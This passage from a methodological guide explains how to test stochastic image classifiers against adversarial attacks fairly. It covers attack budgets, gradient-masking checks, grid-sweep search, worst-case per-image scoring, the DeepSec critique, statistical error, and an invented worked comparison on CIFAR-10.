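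One solution is to train several versions of each model, with stronger and weaker defences, and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Deterministic models can also trade one for the other after training. One entry on RobustBench combines a robust network with a more accurate one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leading entry's, and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

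### Let every attack finish

Giving each attack the same amount of computation favours the stochastic model. If the tester allows 1,000 gradient computations per image, PGD can take 1,000 steps against a deterministic network, but only 50 against a stochastic model that needs 20 draws per step. The attack on the stochastic model therefore stops further from its best result, and the measured accuracy is a looser upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

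Each attack should run until more steps, draws and restarts stop lowering accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the attack on the stochastic model takes 20 times as long, the tester should report that time separately from robustness, because the adversarial examples still exist and the attacker can wait. The effort an attack takes should affect the robustness score only if the threat model limits it, for example by capping the number of queries.

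A fair test of a stochastic model varies the number of random draws per attack step as well as the number of steps. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the accuracy of a stochastic CIFAR-10 model under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. The last figure is higher than the best on RobustBench, even though the model's clean accuracy is only 86.81%. Accuracy levels off as steps increase, but every measurement used five draws per step, so the results don't show how more draws would affect accuracy.

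The attack also has to suit the model. Du and colleagues attacked purification defences with 20 draws per step, using either BPDA or exact gradients. The table shows accuracy on one fresh draw at 8/255:

| Defence | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 80.39% | 43.53% |
| Discrete diffusion | 70.98% | 41.56% |
| Energy-based model | 44.14% | 8.43% |

BPDA works well when a defence barely changes the image, but these three defences change it a lot. A tester who used BPDA on them would overstate their accuracy by 29 to 37 points, no matter how many random draws the attack averaged over.

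Exact gradients make the test slow. Du and colleagues report 13 minutes per image for a full evaluation of the energy-based defence. At that rate, their 510 images would take more than four days and the whole CIFAR-10 test set about 90 days. They therefore save the adversarial images and classify them again separately, which takes 27 seconds per image. A tester who has time to test only a few hundred images should use the same ones for every model.

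A tester can quickly find bugs in an attack by fixing the model's random values to a single draw, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. If the tester expected the randomness to provide the robustness and the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester can bring the randomness back gradually and check that the success rate falls.

### Look for signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list four signs that a defence is masking gradients. Every such defence they knew of showed at least one.

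One sign of a problem with the test is that a single-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD. Plotting the model's loss on one image after each step can help find the cause. The loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps up and down, smaller steps may help. With a stochastic model, the tester should measure the loss on the same set of draws each time, since fresh draws would make it jump regardless of step size.

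Another sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack. In Ye and colleagues' tests, described earlier, Square Attack lowered accuracy about 4 points more than PGD did. The tester should also compare the attacks image by image, because an attack that is stronger on average can still fail on images where a weaker one succeeds.

Randomness also interferes with gradient-free attacks, so a stochastic model can pass this check even if its gradients are useless. Running the black-box attack on the fixed-seed version avoids this problem. Lucas and colleagues suggest that if the attack works much better on that version, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness.

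An attack that fails on some images even with an unlimited budget is also a warning sign. The tester can plot accuracy against ε and check that it falls to zero. If the curve levels off above zero, say at 20%, or rises at any point, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

The last sign is that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random points for each of about 100 images. Against a stochastic model, the tester has to recheck each error on fresh draws from the model.

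A transfer test can reveal the same problem. The tester makes high-confidence adversarial images against a deterministic version of the model, such as one with the noise switched off, and runs them through the stochastic model.

One defence on RobustBench added a new kind of layer to an existing robust network. The combined model had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial images transferred from the original network reduced this to 64.20%, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 7% of the test images.

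Software can run some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for masked gradients before the main test and uses a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between white-box and black-box results. If the threshold means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the 4-point gap in the tests by Ye and colleagues would pass. It is safer to investigate any gap larger than the statistical error.

Passing all the checks doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient and warn against following it blindly.

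### Search a small slice exhaustively

No one can search all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but a search of a few dimensions is feasible. Lucas and colleagues use this to test whether gradients miss adversarial examples, in a method they call *subspace grid-sweep*:

1. Choose *K* perpendicular directions in which the image may change, with *K* between 1 and 6.
2. Divide each direction into *B* values, which gives a grid of *B<sup>K</sup>* points, and keep the points within ε.
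3. Classify the image at every point on the grid.
4. Try the same number of random points in the same slice.
5. Run PGD in that slice and compare which images each method fools.

A grid over two directions with 51 values each has 2,601 points, while a grid over six directions with only nine values each has 531,441. The grid must therefore become coarser as the tester adds directions, and the random points help to cover the gaps between grid points.

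For this test, a stochastic model needs a fixed seed to make it deterministic. Otherwise, the search would pick up chance errors.

Lucas and colleagues tried the method on *k*-winners-take-all, the defence that masks gradients by switching neurons on and off abruptly. They used an L2 budget of 0.5. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each search found, counting an image as vulnerable if any search fooled the model on it.

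| Search | Undefended network | *k*-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 runs | 100% | 91% |

Ten runs of PGD found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, but even 20 runs missed 9% of those on the defended one. The gap was larger in six dimensions, where the grid found all of the vulnerable images and 20 runs of PGD found 83%. The gradients often didn't lead PGD to adversarial examples that existed.

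Results from other attacks support this conclusion. On RobustBench, AutoAttack left a *k*-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy. One run of APGD together with 30 runs of Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 7.40%.

The percentages in the table don't measure robust accuracy, because they leave out every image for which no search found an adversarial example. A good result is also weak evidence, since PGD may work in six dimensions and fail in 3,072. The method is most useful when PGD does badly, because the grid then provides adversarial examples that PGD missed.

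### Keep the worst attack for each image

An attacker can choose the attack that works best on each image, so the score should assume that choice. For a deterministic model *f* and a set of attacks *a*, the worst-case accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a \; \mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Averaging over attacks instead can reverse the ranking, as in this invented example:

| Attack | Model P | Model Q |
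|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80% | 55% |
| Transfer | 85% | 65% |
| PGD | 15% | 45% |
| Average over attacks | 60% | 55% |
| Worst case per image | at most 15% | at most 45% |

Model P wins on average because the test includes two attacks that hardly work on it. Adding more weak attacks would raise its average further.

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) explains that DeepSec made the mistake of ranking defences by their average accuracy over many attacks. On CIFAR-10, a weak form of adversarial training ranked first, although stronger attacks had already shown that this defence was less robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues.

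Averaging was only one of the causes. DeepSec also made its adversarial images on an undefended network and used the same images against the defended ones, so it tested only whether attacks transfer between networks. Its version of Mądry and colleagues' method used a small network and 20 passes through the training data, instead of the original's large network and 83 passes.

DeepSec also compared success rates measured on different sets of images. Against one defence, a single-step attack succeeded on 39% of images and its iterative version on 16.3%. The single-step rate covered only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended network, while the iterative rate covered all 1,000. The single-step attack therefore fooled about 52 images and the iterative one 163.

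If any single error counts as a successful attack, a stochastic model's chance errors add up as more attacks are tried. For each image, the tester should use one set of random draws to find the attack that fools the model most often, then score that attack's adversarial image on fresh draws.

Even then, the result is an average over the test images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on probes chosen to expose failures. Attacks succeeded on these far more often than on ordinary images, and generally with smaller changes. Two models with the same robust accuracy could therefore differ in how badly they fail on the images they handle worst.

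### Work out the statistical error

With *n* test images and a measured accuracy of *p*, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way with 1,000 test images and 1 point with 10,000. This interval reflects only the choice of images. An attack that is too weak can produce a much larger error, which always makes the defence look more robust than it is.

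Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because hard images tend to be hard for both. Only the images on which the models disagree affect the difference. If model A alone survives on *b* images and model B alone on *c*, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For example, if A alone is correct under attack on 70 of 1,000 images and B alone on 50, A leads by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points. If the two models had each had accuracy near 50% on separate sets of 1,000 images, the interval would have been about ±4.4 points.

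Three other sources of variation need separate measurements. Classifying the saved images several times measures the effect of the model's random draws, and repeating the attack with new random starts measures the effect of the attack's randomness. Training each model several times shows whether a result came from a lucky run. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of three runs on 10,000 images has an interval of at least 2 points either way, rather than 1.

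The variation between runs can be much larger than the gap between two defences. Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs of the same attack on the same model could easily differ by 10 points. DeepSec reported no error bars, and Carlini concluded that many of its comparisons between attacks would not have been statistically significant.

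### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this table are invented. It compares three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training data, on the same 1,000 images. The stochastic model has noise in its layers during both training and testing, and each test prediction uses one draw of the noise. The control is the stochastic model with the noise switched off. The L∞ budget is 8/255, and the L2 budget for Carlini-Wagner is 0.5. Every entry is the accuracy on the saved images, with fresh noise draws for the stochastic model.

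| Test | Deterministic | Stochastic | Noise switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| FGSM, one draw | 56% | **67%** | 57% |
| Default Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0, one draw | 60% | **78%** | 61% |
| PGD, 50 steps, one draw per step | 51% | **61%** | 52% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 20 draws per step | 51% | **55%** | 52% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 20 draws per step | 50% | 50% | **51%** |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 draws, successes confirmed on fresh draws | 58% | 57% | **59%** |
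| Worst L∞ attack per image, with transfer | 49% | 47% | 49% |

A paper that stopped after the third row would report that the stochastic model was 11 points more robust under FGSM and 18 points under Carlini-Wagner. The FGSM lead comes mostly from noise in the gradient, and the Carlini-Wagner lead comes from images that barely crossed the decision boundary on one random draw and crossed back on the next.

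Averaging 20 draws reduces the stochastic model's lead under PGD from 10 points to 4, and a longer attack removes it. The deterministic network loses only one point over the same three rows because its attack had nearly converged after 50 steps. If the tester had allowed both attacks 1,000 gradients per image, the stochastic model would still have looked better, at 55% against 50%.

In the Carlini-Wagner test, checking each success on fresh draws forces the attack to move the image far enough to fool most draws. The stochastic model loses 21 points of accuracy, and the other two lose 2 points each.

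In the last row, adversarial images made on the network without noise fool the stochastic model in a few more cases. If the models disagree on 120 images, as in the earlier example, the remaining 2-point gap is within the statistical error. The test therefore doesn't show that the stochastic model is less robust than the others. But it gives no reason to keep the noise at test time, since the same network does at least as well without it.
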